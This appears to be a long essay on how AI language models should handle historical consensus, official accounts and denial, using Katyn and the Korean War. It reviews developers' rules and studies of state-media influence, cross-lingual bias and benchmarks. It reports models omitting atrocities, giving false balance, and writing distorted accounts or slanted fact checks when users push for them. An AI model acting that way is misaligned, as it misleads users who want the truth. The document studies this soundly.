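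Some arithmetic shows the appeal of deferring to historians. Suppose they are right on 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, a model's own reading of the evidence is right on 70 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the model always adopts the historians' answer, it will be right 90 percent of the time. If it follows its own reading in a random half of the disagreements, it will be right only 80 percent of the time. The model can assign high confidence to its answer each time it departs from the historians and still be less accurate overall.

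However, the model's own reading is still useful for deciding how confident to be.

| The model's own reading | How often this happens | Chance that the historians are right |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the historians | 66 percent | 95 percent |
| Disagrees with them | 34 percent | 79 percent |

A model that discarded its reading would always give the historians' answer with 90 percent confidence. A model that kept it would give the same answers, but with 95 percent confidence in some cases and 79 percent in others. So following Zagzebski's policy gives the best answer here but loses information about how likely that answer is to be wrong.

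Lackey's more worrying objection is that someone who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. A Polish student in 1975 who took the Burdenko commission as her authority on Katyn would have had to ignore that her grandfather's letters stopped in the spring of 1940. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence that a listener may weigh and sometimes reject.

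Zagzebski can reply that people use their own judgment to decide whom to trust, and can withdraw that trust. The student's knowledge of the letters might convince her that the commission was not an authority. That reply is reasonable, but if the letters can count against the commission's reliability, they were never fully replaced. The policy works best for narrow technical questions, where an outsider's own reasons are close to worthless. A model that cannot examine the paper and ink of a supposed Hitler diary should accept what the laboratory found.

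### Counting experts as part of the evidence

Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), which is mostly about disagreements between equals, sets out the "total evidence view". On this view, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the documents and what others have concluded from them. As more people independently agree, their opinions can outweigh almost anything one person thinks the documents show.

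This policy handles the cases in earlier sections well. It gives great weight to the view of a large, free and varied group of historians while leaving that view open to challenge, and it gives almost no weight to the view of a frightened group. It also lets a newly released telegram count as evidence immediately, before anyone has polled historians about it.

The main difficulty is counting the same evidence twice. Historians who say that Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea have already taken the telegrams into account. If a model adds the telegrams to the historians' opinions as though they were separate evidence, it will be too confident. Amateurs also tend to overrate the pieces of evidence they happen to know.

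Goldman's formula measures how much a further opinion adds once the earlier ones are known. A language model's opinion will often add very little, because most of what it has read about the telegrams comes from Weathersby and other historians, so its agreement with them is only partly independent. The 95 percent in the table depended on the mistakes being unrelated, so a model that merely echoes the historians should stay at 90 percent. But a model can sometimes do something the historians haven't done, such as compare accounts in five languages or notice that a dozen books all cite one memorandum. Its judgment then deserves more weight, as a human reader's would.

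### Due weight

Wikipedia's policy for reporting is that editors should represent the significant views in reliable published sources "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint" in those sources. A majority view gets the most space, a substantial minority view gets less and has its leading supporters named, and a tiny minority view may not be mentioned at all in a general article. For instance, the article on the Earth does not give equal space to the view that it is flat.

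This rule, known as due weight, suits a project run by strangers because editors don't have to establish who is right. They only have to agree on what reliable sources contain, which outsiders can check. Under the same policy, editors should state uncontested facts plainly, without phrases such as "according to historians", and attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse encountered the rule's weakness when he tried to correct Wikipedia's article on the Haymarket trial. In 1886 someone threw a bomb at police in Chicago, and a court convicted eight anarchists. The article said the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting them with the bombing, but Messer-Kruse knew from the trial records that prosecutors had called more than a hundred witnesses over several weeks. He describes in *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012) how editors reversed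 his changes because most published histories disagreed with him. After his own book came out, they told him that a single book was still a minority view.

The editors had a point, because cranks also cite primary documents and complain that everyone has ignored them. But the dispute was about what a trial record contained, and one person who has read the transcript is a better source on that than ten books that repeat an older book. The rule would work better if editors gave weight to historians who had examined the relevant evidence and discounted those who had copied earlier accounts. A model should do the same with a new archival release. If three specialists have read the files, the model should present their findings prominently from the start and note how few people have checked them.

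Due weight also doesn't establish how confident a model should be in each view. A model could describe every school of Korean War scholarship in the right proportion without being able to judge which was right. Because the rule measures prominence in print, it can also have the same problem as learning from frequency in training text.

### False balance and false certainty

False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as about equally credible. An example would be saying today that some blame the Soviets for Katyn and others blame the Germans. False certainty means presenting a claim as settled when the evidence leaves real doubt, as when someone in 1951 stated flatly that Moscow had ordered the invasion of South Korea.

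Journalists have a long record of false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it. The error was hard for reporters to see because they were following a professional norm of fairness.

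Telling readers how many experts hold each view may not be enough to prevent false balance. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many experts took each side of various questions, and also showed some of them a comment from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided. If his result carries over to chatbots, a model that writes "nearly all historians reject this" and then gives the rejected view a full paragraph makes it harder for readers to see how strongly historians agree.

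A general habit of caution reduces false certainty but increases false balance, and a general habit of confidence does the reverse. If a model adds "historians continue to debate this" to every answer, readers can't tell a settled question, such as who carried out the Katyn massacre, from an open one, such as what the Kaiser intended in 1914. It is better for the model to attach doubt to a particular claim and give the reason, such as a missing record of the meeting at which Stalin agreed to the war. Anthropic calls one source of false balance "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people.

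### The developers' own rules

Companies have written relevant rules, though none with historians in mind. Anthropic's, from January 2026, come closest to the total evidence view. Under these rules, Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when that puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". A model that followed these rules would not have had to accept what governments said about Katyn.

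The rules give less guidance on what makes a reason good enough. A government ministry and a free, varied community of scholars are very different authorities, and Anthropic has no separate advice about the second. On political topics, its guidance is closer to due weight. It wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus", to prefer neutral terms and to keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals do with the public. A question about the Korean War is both historical and political in Seoul or Beijing. Anthropic also tells Claude to stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics, which suggests that Claude shouldn't hedge about who invaded just because the question is politically disputed.

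Businesses that build products on Claude can, for example, turn off balanced perspectives for debate practice, but they can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A school service could ask Claude to argue that Germany carried out the Katyn massacre if its pupils know this is an exercise, but it couldn't have Claude teach that claim as the truth.

OpenAI's rules, published as the Model Spec, have been closest to due weight. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a section of an earlier version, "Assume an objective point of view", whose central idea was to represent "significant viewpoints from reliable sources" fairly. Under that version, the model was also meant to avoid false balance and give the most detail on the best-supported views. OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.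 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

In history, deciding which questions have sides matters more than permitting the model to take one. A model that treats responsibility for the Katyn massacre as a factual question can name the killers at once, but a rule that makes the user first ask it to choose a side creates false balance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. "Who started the Korean War?" would be a more instructive example because only part of it has a firm answer.

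xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, took the most openly anti-deferential line. It began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorized change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other things. The published text told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and added, "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The word "blindly" leaves room for reasonable trust. But an instruction to be skeptical of one group is poor guidance unless it also explains when that group deserves belief. A habitually suspicious model would raise many false alarms.

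In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then removed the instruction within days. That month xAI also instructed Grok to look for sources "representing all parties" when a question involved current events or subjective claims. This could easily produce false balance on Katyn, where Moscow is one of the parties. xAI has changed Grok's instructions often, so these are evidence of what it wanted in 2025 and may not describe Grok now.

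The US government has rules too, but only for models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put historical accuracy first and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing both principles into contracts.

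The truth-seeking principle appears compatible with the total evidence view, and the sentence about uncertainty is a good rule when files are still closed. But the order does not settle who decides what is historically accurate. The customer is a government, which has official accounts to protect. If such a contract had existed in 1965, a model that doubted the second Tonkin attack might have been accurate, but an official checking its answers against the record of the Senate hearings would have marked it wrong. The order's sponsors would reply that they were responding to real errors, including an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. Those errors were easy to identify, but the hard cases are claims on which the government itself is mistaken.

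Models don't always follow written rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic warns readers to remember the gap "between intention and reality". When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. These averages cover everything from tone to dangerous requests, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle history.

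### When one system answers everyone

A model that gets Katyn wrong may mislead millions of people in the same week, while a historian would mislead only her readers. But relying on one model need not raise the average number of people misled. Suppose 1,000 students use twenty textbooks, fifty students to a book, and each book independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about some claim. On average, 100 students will learn the error. If all 1,000 use one model with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the average is also 100.

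Somebody is more likely to notice an error when the students use twenty different books than when they all use one model. With twenty books, some students almost certainly have the right answer, and a class that compares notes will find the disagreement. If they all use one model, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 students are wrong together, in which case comparing notes only reassures them. Several models would help only if they made different mistakes, which is doubtful when their developers train them on much of the same text.

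Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Its examples concern dangerous chemicals, but the exercise suits history just as well. In 1970, the people asking "Did Kennedy trade missiles with Khrushchev?" would have included schoolchildren, diplomats looking for lessons about Vietnam and perhaps one graduate student choosing a thesis. "No, he refused" would have satisfied the children, but it might also have convinced the student that there was nothing to find.

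Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) studies a version of this problem with simulated scientists, who choose between two methods, test the one they prefer and share results with the colleagues they are connected to. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled faster, but they settled on the worse method more often. An early run of bad luck could persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have shown it was better. One of Zollman's examples is the 1954 study that seemed to refute the bacterial theory of ulcers.

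Later work by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the effect appears only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the methods. Many archival questions resemble this, since only a handful of people read the files and the decisive documents are missing. But historians don't choose between methods with measurable success rates, so the simulations are a reason to worry but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect among historians.

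Models may also make agreement among historians less informative. If historians increasingly use one model to summarize the literature, their conclusions will depend partly on the same summary. Later models will then learn from the books those historians write, and may treat their conclusions as independent support for the consensus.

Models should not pretend to doubt things in order to protect dissent. The graduate student in 1970 needed to hear where the evidence for Kennedy's refusal was weak and which records would resolve the matter, and a model could have told her this without believing in the missile trade. A theory with a 10 percent chance of being true can be well worth one person's thesis. A model can assert the majority view and still help her build the best case against it. That case misleads nobody because both of them understand it as an exercise, which Anthropic calls a performative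 assertion.

Deniers can ask for the same help. Anthropic promises to give the best case for "most viewpoints", which leaves room to refuse. It is useful to help someone find documents that could refute their theory, whatever their motives, but it is never useful to invent a document for them.

A single AI system could be corrected faster than a library. Textbooks with the old account of an event stay in classrooms for years after an archive opens, while a developer can correct a model for everyone at once. But somebody at the company has to notice the release, and the correction has to change the model's essays as well as its one-line answers.

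### Three sample answers

Here is an answer that a model could give today to the question of who carried out the Katyn killings.

> The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, shot almost 22,000 Polish prisoners in the spring of 1940. Stalin and other members of the Politburo had approved the killings on 5 March. The Soviet government blamed Germany until 1990, and some Russian officials and writers have revived that claim, but the evidence is strongly against it. To reopen the question, someone would have to show that the signed order is a forgery and explain why the prisoners' letters stopped more than a year before the Germans arrived.

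The first two sentences assert facts without naming anyone who believes them. Adding "most historians think" would be accurate, but listeners often take such phrases as a sign of doubt. The third sentence reports the Soviet account, since a user may well come across it, and immediately rejects it. If the sentence ended at "revived that claim", readers would have to guess how seriously to take the claim. The last sentence sets a very high standard for changing the answer, but real evidence could meet it.

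If someone had asked in 1985 who started the Korean War, a good answer would have been more hesitant.

> North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, though its government says it was counterattacking. Who decided on the invasion is less clear. President Truman and most early historians held Moscow responsible. Some later scholars put more weight on a struggle inside Korea that began in 1945. Khrushchev's memoirs describe the plan as Kim Il Sung's idea, which Stalin approved. His account is plausible because North Korea relied on Soviet weapons, but no outsider has seen the Soviet, Chinese or North Korean records. Messages between Kim and Stalin from the months before the attack could confirm or refute it.

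The answer plainly asserts only the invasion. It reports North Korea's denial after the main clause, which signals that the denial changes little. On the decision to invade, it reports competing views and then makes a modest judgment of its own, that Khrushchev's version is "plausible". A model that adopted the majority view would have named Stalin, and a due-weight answer might have stopped after listing the positions. The judgment turned out to be right, but the answer would have been good even if the telegrams had shown Stalin pushing Kim into the war, because its stated confidence matched the evidence then available.

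The same question today deserves this answer.

> North Korea started the Korean War by invading the South on 25 June 1950. Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that Kim Il Sung had pressed for the invasion and that Stalin, who refused throughout 1949, approved it in the spring of 1950 with Mao's consent. If you mean the conflict behind the invasion, many historians trace it to the division of Korea in 1945 and the violence that followed, and they disagree about how to divide responsibility. No record of Stalin's talks with Kim that April has been released. Such a record could change what historians think about Stalin's motives, but it is very unlikely to change their conclusion about who invaded.

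The answer now asserts that Kim took the initiative and Stalin approved, instead of reporting it, and cites the documents that justify the change. It still only reports the deeper causes, because the telegrams could not settle them. It no longer includes Pyongyang's account. A user who asks about that account should certainly get it, but a short answer doesn't need to repeat a claim that even the order of events on 24 June contradicts. For a user in Seoul or Beijing, who may have learned a different version at school, it would help to add a sentence about that version and what is wrong with it.

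A student writing about Cold War scholarship might also ask a current model the 1985 question as one about the past. The model should then report most of the second answer as what people believed at the time, and add what the telegrams later showed. The wording would hardly change, so a student who missed the date could mistake a forty-year-old opinion for the model's own.

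## What current models do with official accounts and denial

Nobody seems to have tested systematically whether real models describe Katyn or the start of the Korean War as carefully as those sample answers do. But researchers have studied whether state-controlled media affect what models write about governments, and how often models repeat distorted accounts of other events. Models do fairly well when asked what happened, but much worse when asked to argue for a false version.

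### From state media to a model's answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on state media. It reports six linked studies, five of them about China. The team collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long stretches of wording from these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models that includes about 189 million documents in Chinese.

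More than 3.1 million of those documents (1.64 percent) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still train on most of the state's text.

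Companies rarely reveal what they train on, so the second study looked for traces of this text in commercial models. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. That rate was at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the models had very probably seen the state's text in training.

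The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and further trained copies of it on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages called it an autocratic state.

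This is the only one of the six studies that can directly show cause and effect, but it may exaggerate the effect. The model was trained on the state's articles last, whereas a commercial model trains on them mixed in with everything else, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more.

The fourth study therefore asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Translators' choices could give away the original language, so nine research assistants saw both answers in one language, without labels, and chose the one that reflected better on its subject. For 70 questions about China, they chose GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time. For 191 questions about other topics, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

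When models did the judging, the gap was wider for the larger models. Claude Sonnet's answer to the question in Chinese was the more favorable one in 68.8 percent of comparisons, and Claude Opus's was in 88.2 percent. The fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions, 822 from ChatGPT logs and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Asking in Chinese also made several models more favorable to Russia and North Korea.

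The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. These include Poland and Vietnam but not Russia, China or the two Koreas. The team asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favor its government. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language.

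Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so this correlation alone proves little. To check whether people write more politely in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. Politeness is therefore a poor explanation, but sincere patriotism remains possible because it would also concern only the writer's own country.

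### A favorable answer may still be true

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, that they could identify only part of the text the state had influenced, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical model trained without such text. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. That seems right for China, where they traced the same text from government scripts to training data and then showed that it could change a model. Their argument about the 37 countries in the last study relies on analogy.

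A more important limit for history is that the judges only chose which of two answers was more favorable. Their choices don't show how large the difference was or which answer was more accurate, and an English answer could be unfairly hostile to China. The questions were also about leaders, institutions and political systems, not about who started the Korean War, so a model could praise the Communist Party in Chinese and still name North Korea as the attacker.

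Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, led a repeat of the tests on newer models for Waight and colleagues' companion website, and the main results held. Every newer model was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable the answers in its national language tended to be, with a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries. Newer models also completed far more of the state's phrases from memory than older ones did. Among nine newer models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages.

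That last result shows why a small gap between languages isn't necessarily good news. A model that repeats the official account in every language has no gap. A company could also close the gap by having its model translate every question into English first, but the state's text would still be in the training data.

### The same history in two languages

Models learn from texts that often give different accounts of history in different languages. In June 1940, the Soviet Union took the region of Bessarabia from Romania. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares 29 versions of Wikipedia articles about this from 2005 to 2024. Both the Romanian and the Russian editions now acknowledge the pact between Hitler and Stalin that preceded the annexation. But the Romanian edition has consistently covered the deportations that followed, while the Russian one barely mentioned them until 2024. Such an omission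 can leave readers with a different history even if everything in the article is true.

Models reproduce some of these differences. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) tested models on statements about Romania's past in several languages and measured how often the answers in each language agreed with the overall majority. Agreement was nearly perfect on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania. On the population of Transylvania, which Hungary and Romania have long disputed, the score for Hungarian was only 0.38. The score measures conformity, not accuracy. If Hungarian historians had found something that everyone else had missed, a model trained on their work would get the same low score.

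The only direct test on the Korean War seems to be a single question in Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025). Asked who started the war, DeepSeek answered that North Korea had invaded the South. This is encouraging because Chinese textbooks name no attacker, and DeepSeek had repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang in the same series of questions. But the article gives the Korean War answer in only one language, and DeepSeek's answer to another question changed with the language. It described the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima as disputed when asked in English, but as Korean when asked in Korean.

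South Korea's intelligence service found that DeepSeek's answers about ancient history also varied by language, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*. The answers concerned the Northeast Project, a Chinese research program that treats some early kingdoms as part of Chinese history, though Koreans regard them as their own. In Korean, DeepSeek said there were various perspectives on whether the project was legitimate. In English and Chinese, it called the project legitimate and in China's interest. The English answer was no more neutral than the Chinese one, so English is not always a safe baseline.

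No published test appears to compare models' answers about Katyn in Polish, Russian and English. The closest study is *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), which covers atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. It tested early versions of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, all long since replaced. About 70 percent of ChatGPT's and Bard's English answers to general questions about the Holocaust were accurate, but answers about specific massacres were usually worse. In most respects, answers in Russian were no better than those in English. On violence against Poles, however, ChatGPT and Bing Chat did unusually well in Russian, possibly because Russian-language texts cover those killings more accurately.

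That exception is a reason not to rank languages by how free their press is. Ukrainian nationalists carried out much of the violence against Poles, and Moscow has an interest in publicizing it. A government that lies about its own crimes may document an enemy's crimes quite well, so in Russian a model could be more accurate about those killings and less accurate about Katyn.

Developers can also change how a model behaves in one language by training it further. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares an open model with three versions adapted by other developers, using questions about Russian disinformation. One of them, Lapa, strayed furthest from the factual position in Russian. Over ten expert-style questions, its total deviation from the consensus was 95 points in English, 120 in Ukrainian and 185 in Russian. In Russian it gave the factual position an average of 50.5 percent, treating fact and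 disinformation as about equally credible. Yet on the annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the same score.

A scarcity of text about an event may affect models' answers as much as propaganda does. In November 2024, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on claims that deniers make about four mass atrocities (*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, 2025). They asked each question in English and in one other language, and required a yes or no with a justification.

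| Atrocity | Second language | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine | Ukrainian | 2 of 90 |
| The Holocaust | German | 5 of 90 |
| The genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda | French | 10 of 90 |
| The Cambodian genocide | Khmer | 20 of 100 |

Of the 370 answers, 37 were wrong, and 18 of the 20 errors about Cambodia were in Khmer. Some repeated the claim that Vietnam had carried out the genocide. But only about 0.12 percent of the web is in Khmer, and Mixtral could hardly use the language. It once answered "Angkor Wat" when asked who was responsible. Such incompetence isn't denial, though it could still mislead a Cambodian student. When the researchers repeated the test four months later, 96 percent of the yes-or-no answers were the same, and most of the improvement came from Mixtral's answers in Khmer.

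Ukrainian also makes up only 0.44 percent of the web, but the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English, so the amount of text in a language can't be the whole explanation. Writers have argued about the Holodomor at length in several languages, and a model may be able to use what it learned in one language when answering in another.

### Omission, false balance and endorsement

Ortu and colleagues built their benchmark, HistoricalMisinfo, partly to catch models that give a true answer but leave out the worst part of an event. A yes-or-no test can catch a model that accepts a false claim, but it misses this kind of omission. The benchmark contains 500 events from 45 countries and regions, more than half of them from the Cold War. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account and a "revisionist" one that a government or political movement had promoted. They mostly use "revisionist"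 to mean distorted or denialist.

A model then wrote eleven requests about each event, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a fact check, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a social media post. Five models answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models judged the answers, and an answer counted as non-factual if at least two of them decided it was not closer to the factual account. In a second round, the requests pushed for the distorted version, for example by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations".

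| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral requests | Non-factual answers when the request pushed the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Under neutral requests, the models rarely endorsed a false account outright. The judges gave that rating to between 0.8 and 4.2 percent of each model's non-factual answers. Even for Mistral, the weakest model, this was only about 1.3 percent of all answers. Most of the other failures were false balance or omissions, such as describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Omission made up 54.5 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers, and false balance made up 28.5 percent. False balance was more common in Grok-3-mini's non-factual answers, at 44.7 percent.

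Omission is probably more common because it is so easy. A model has to contradict a great deal of its training text to say that Germany carried out the Katyn massacre, but it can write that "thousands of Polish officers died at Katyn during the war" and leave out who killed them. Many official accounts do the same, as when Chinese textbooks say that war "broke out" in Korea. A model can pick up such phrases without picking up any false claim. Training a model to be polite and even-handed may add to the problem, since euphemisms can seem tactful.

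Requests for social media posts, museum labels, speeches and debate arguments produced the most non-factual answers, while requests for fact checks and textbook chapters produced few. A post of 280 characters leaves little room for the number of victims, and people seldom list a country's crimes in a commemorative speech. Some of the false balance came from the debate requests themselves, which asked for arguments on both sides, although the judges were supposed to fail an answer unless the evidence or conclusion favored the factual account.

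Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, found similar omissions without using scores. They questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral in Finnish, Swedish and English about disputed parts of Nordic history. When asked about the "responsibility" of the Finnish forest industry, the chatbots mostly described steady progress toward sustainability, much as the industry does. They largely left out the environmental damage and the views of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of the region, unless the question mentioned them.

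Some of the failures reported in HistoricalMisinfo were ordinary mistakes that did not repeat an official account. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet government hid the disaster. One request was for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union that year, without naming it. The model invented a dam failure that killed hundreds of people.

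The percentages also depend on who is judging. One judge failed 8.3 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28.2 percent. When five people rated a sample of 30 answers, their majority verdict matched that of the judges 86.2 percent of the time. This supports the general pattern, but 30 answers are too few to settle whether a model's true rate is 10 percent or 20. Some of the figures for single countries are weaker still. Iran's rate was the highest, at 52.7 percent, but it was based on one event. Guinea's 38.4 percent, from 50 events, is more informative, especially compared with Germany's 11.4 percent from 75. Nazi crimes are among the best documented in the world, while much less has been written in English about Guinea under its first president.

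All five models were medium-sized, and much stronger ones now exist. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models in 2026 with 75 questions about Russian propaganda in three languages. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2, while Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. The ranking warrants some caution because another Claude model graded the answers, although disinformation experts had checked its grading. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

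These better results come mostly from falsehoods that fact-checkers have already refuted in public, so a model can reject them by repeating the refutation. In 1970, a model would have had no such help with Kennedy's secret missile trade, because nearly every book repeated the official account.

Strong models can also mishandle a source that contains an official account. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on three years of the Polish school-leaving exam in history. The models scored near the maximum, though somewhat lower on Polish history than on world history. One recurring mistake was to reason from what a source said when the task was to analyze the source itself. Someone who read the Burdenko report that way would wrongly conclude that the Germans shot the prisoners at Katyn.

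### Writing a false account on request

The jump to more than 80 percent in the second round, which Ortu and colleagues call a "systemic robustness failure", is weak evidence about what the models believe. Qwen3-32B gave non-factual answers to 13.9 percent of the neutral requests and 94.5 percent of the slanted ones, about the same events. If both sets of answers expressed its beliefs, its beliefs about most of those events would have had to change with the wording of the request. It is much more likely that the model could give the factual account but wrote what the user wanted.

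Anthropic's rules treat a one-sided speech written on request as performative, not as a sincere assertion. That defends a model that writes a patriotic speech for a user who asked for one, but the second round also included requests for fact checks. A user who asks for a fact check, even in slanted words, still wants to know whether the claims are true, and a false answer deceives them. The overall percentages combine both kinds of request, so they don't measure how often a model misled someone who asked a sincere question.

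Slanted questions can produce misleading answers even when no one has asked for a one-sided text. Pelevina and Mervaala asked ChatGPT and Mistral how NATO's growing presence in the Nordic countries undermines the security of Indigenous peoples, and separately how it improves their security. The models largely accepted both premises. A reader who asked only one of the questions would not have learned how readily the models supported the opposite view.

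Texts written on request can also do harm, whether or not they match the model's own view. Visitors who read a museum label, for example, don't see the instructions that produced it. In a sample of political messages to ChatGPT in Chinese, Waight and colleagues found that half were requests to write something for school or work, and only 30 percent were requests for information or an opinion. If later models train on those essays, nothing in the training data will show which ones were written to order. High compliance with such requests is therefore a good reason to worry about misuse, but it is a poor measure of what a model's own view is.

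Conversely, a system can withhold an answer that its model has produced. Ihor Samokhodskyi tested six models on Russia's war against Ukraine and describes the results in the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*. He recorded Alice, a Russian chatbot, producing a truthful answer about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha before the system censored it. Anyone who saw only the final reply would have learned about the censorship policy but not what the model could say.

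### When the answer key is the consensus

HistoricalMisinfo's instructions to the judges label one account "ground truth" and the other "disinformation". Those labels are fair for the Holocaust or Stalin's antisemitic campaigns. But no professional historians helped build the benchmark, and Ortu and colleagues describe it as an approximation of current historical consensus. At least one entry needed a historian's review, since its title dates Guinea's cultural revolution to 1960 and its text dates it to 1968.

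Even a test that summarized the consensus perfectly would repeat any errors in it. A test built in 1965 would have listed the second Gulf of Tonkin attack as true, so a model that mentioned Captain Herrick's doubts would probably have failed for false balance.

The judges' instructions tell them to accept plausible scholarly explanations when historians debate a cause, provided these don't support the propaganda. But the judges compare an answer with two finished accounts and don't grade its handling of evidence, which is what separates justified revision from denial. Hanyok and Mukhin both rejected an accepted account. Hanyok did so after comparing 122 reports and translations, whereas Mukhin declared the key documents forged. A score for closeness to the accepted account would not distinguish between them. HistoricalMisinfo can therefore show how often a model departs from present-day scholarship,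 but not whether the model would recognize a good reason to depart from it.

Having experts write the questions helps only partly. Ulloa and colleagues include specialists on the atrocities they tested, but some of their answers are still debatable. Their key gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia. Yet they note in a footnote that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes found that it did, so a model that answered in line with the verdict would have lost a point.

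Another question was whether estimates of around 80,000 deaths at Majdanek, a German camp in occupied Poland, are exaggerated. The answer key has "no" as the correct answer. Gemini answered "yes" in German, because a historian's 2005 estimate put the number at 78,000. That was a poor label for such a small difference, and deniers do use every lowered death toll as an excuse to doubt the rest, but the correction came from research.

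More encouragingly, when asked in the same test whether four million people died at Auschwitz, the models correctly answered no all ten times. Four million was the Soviet government's figure from 1945, which historians later reduced to about 1.1 million. The models rejected that official number without denying the crime. A benchmark that took its answers from Soviet publications would have marked all ten answers as denial.

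## How to test a model on history that was overturned

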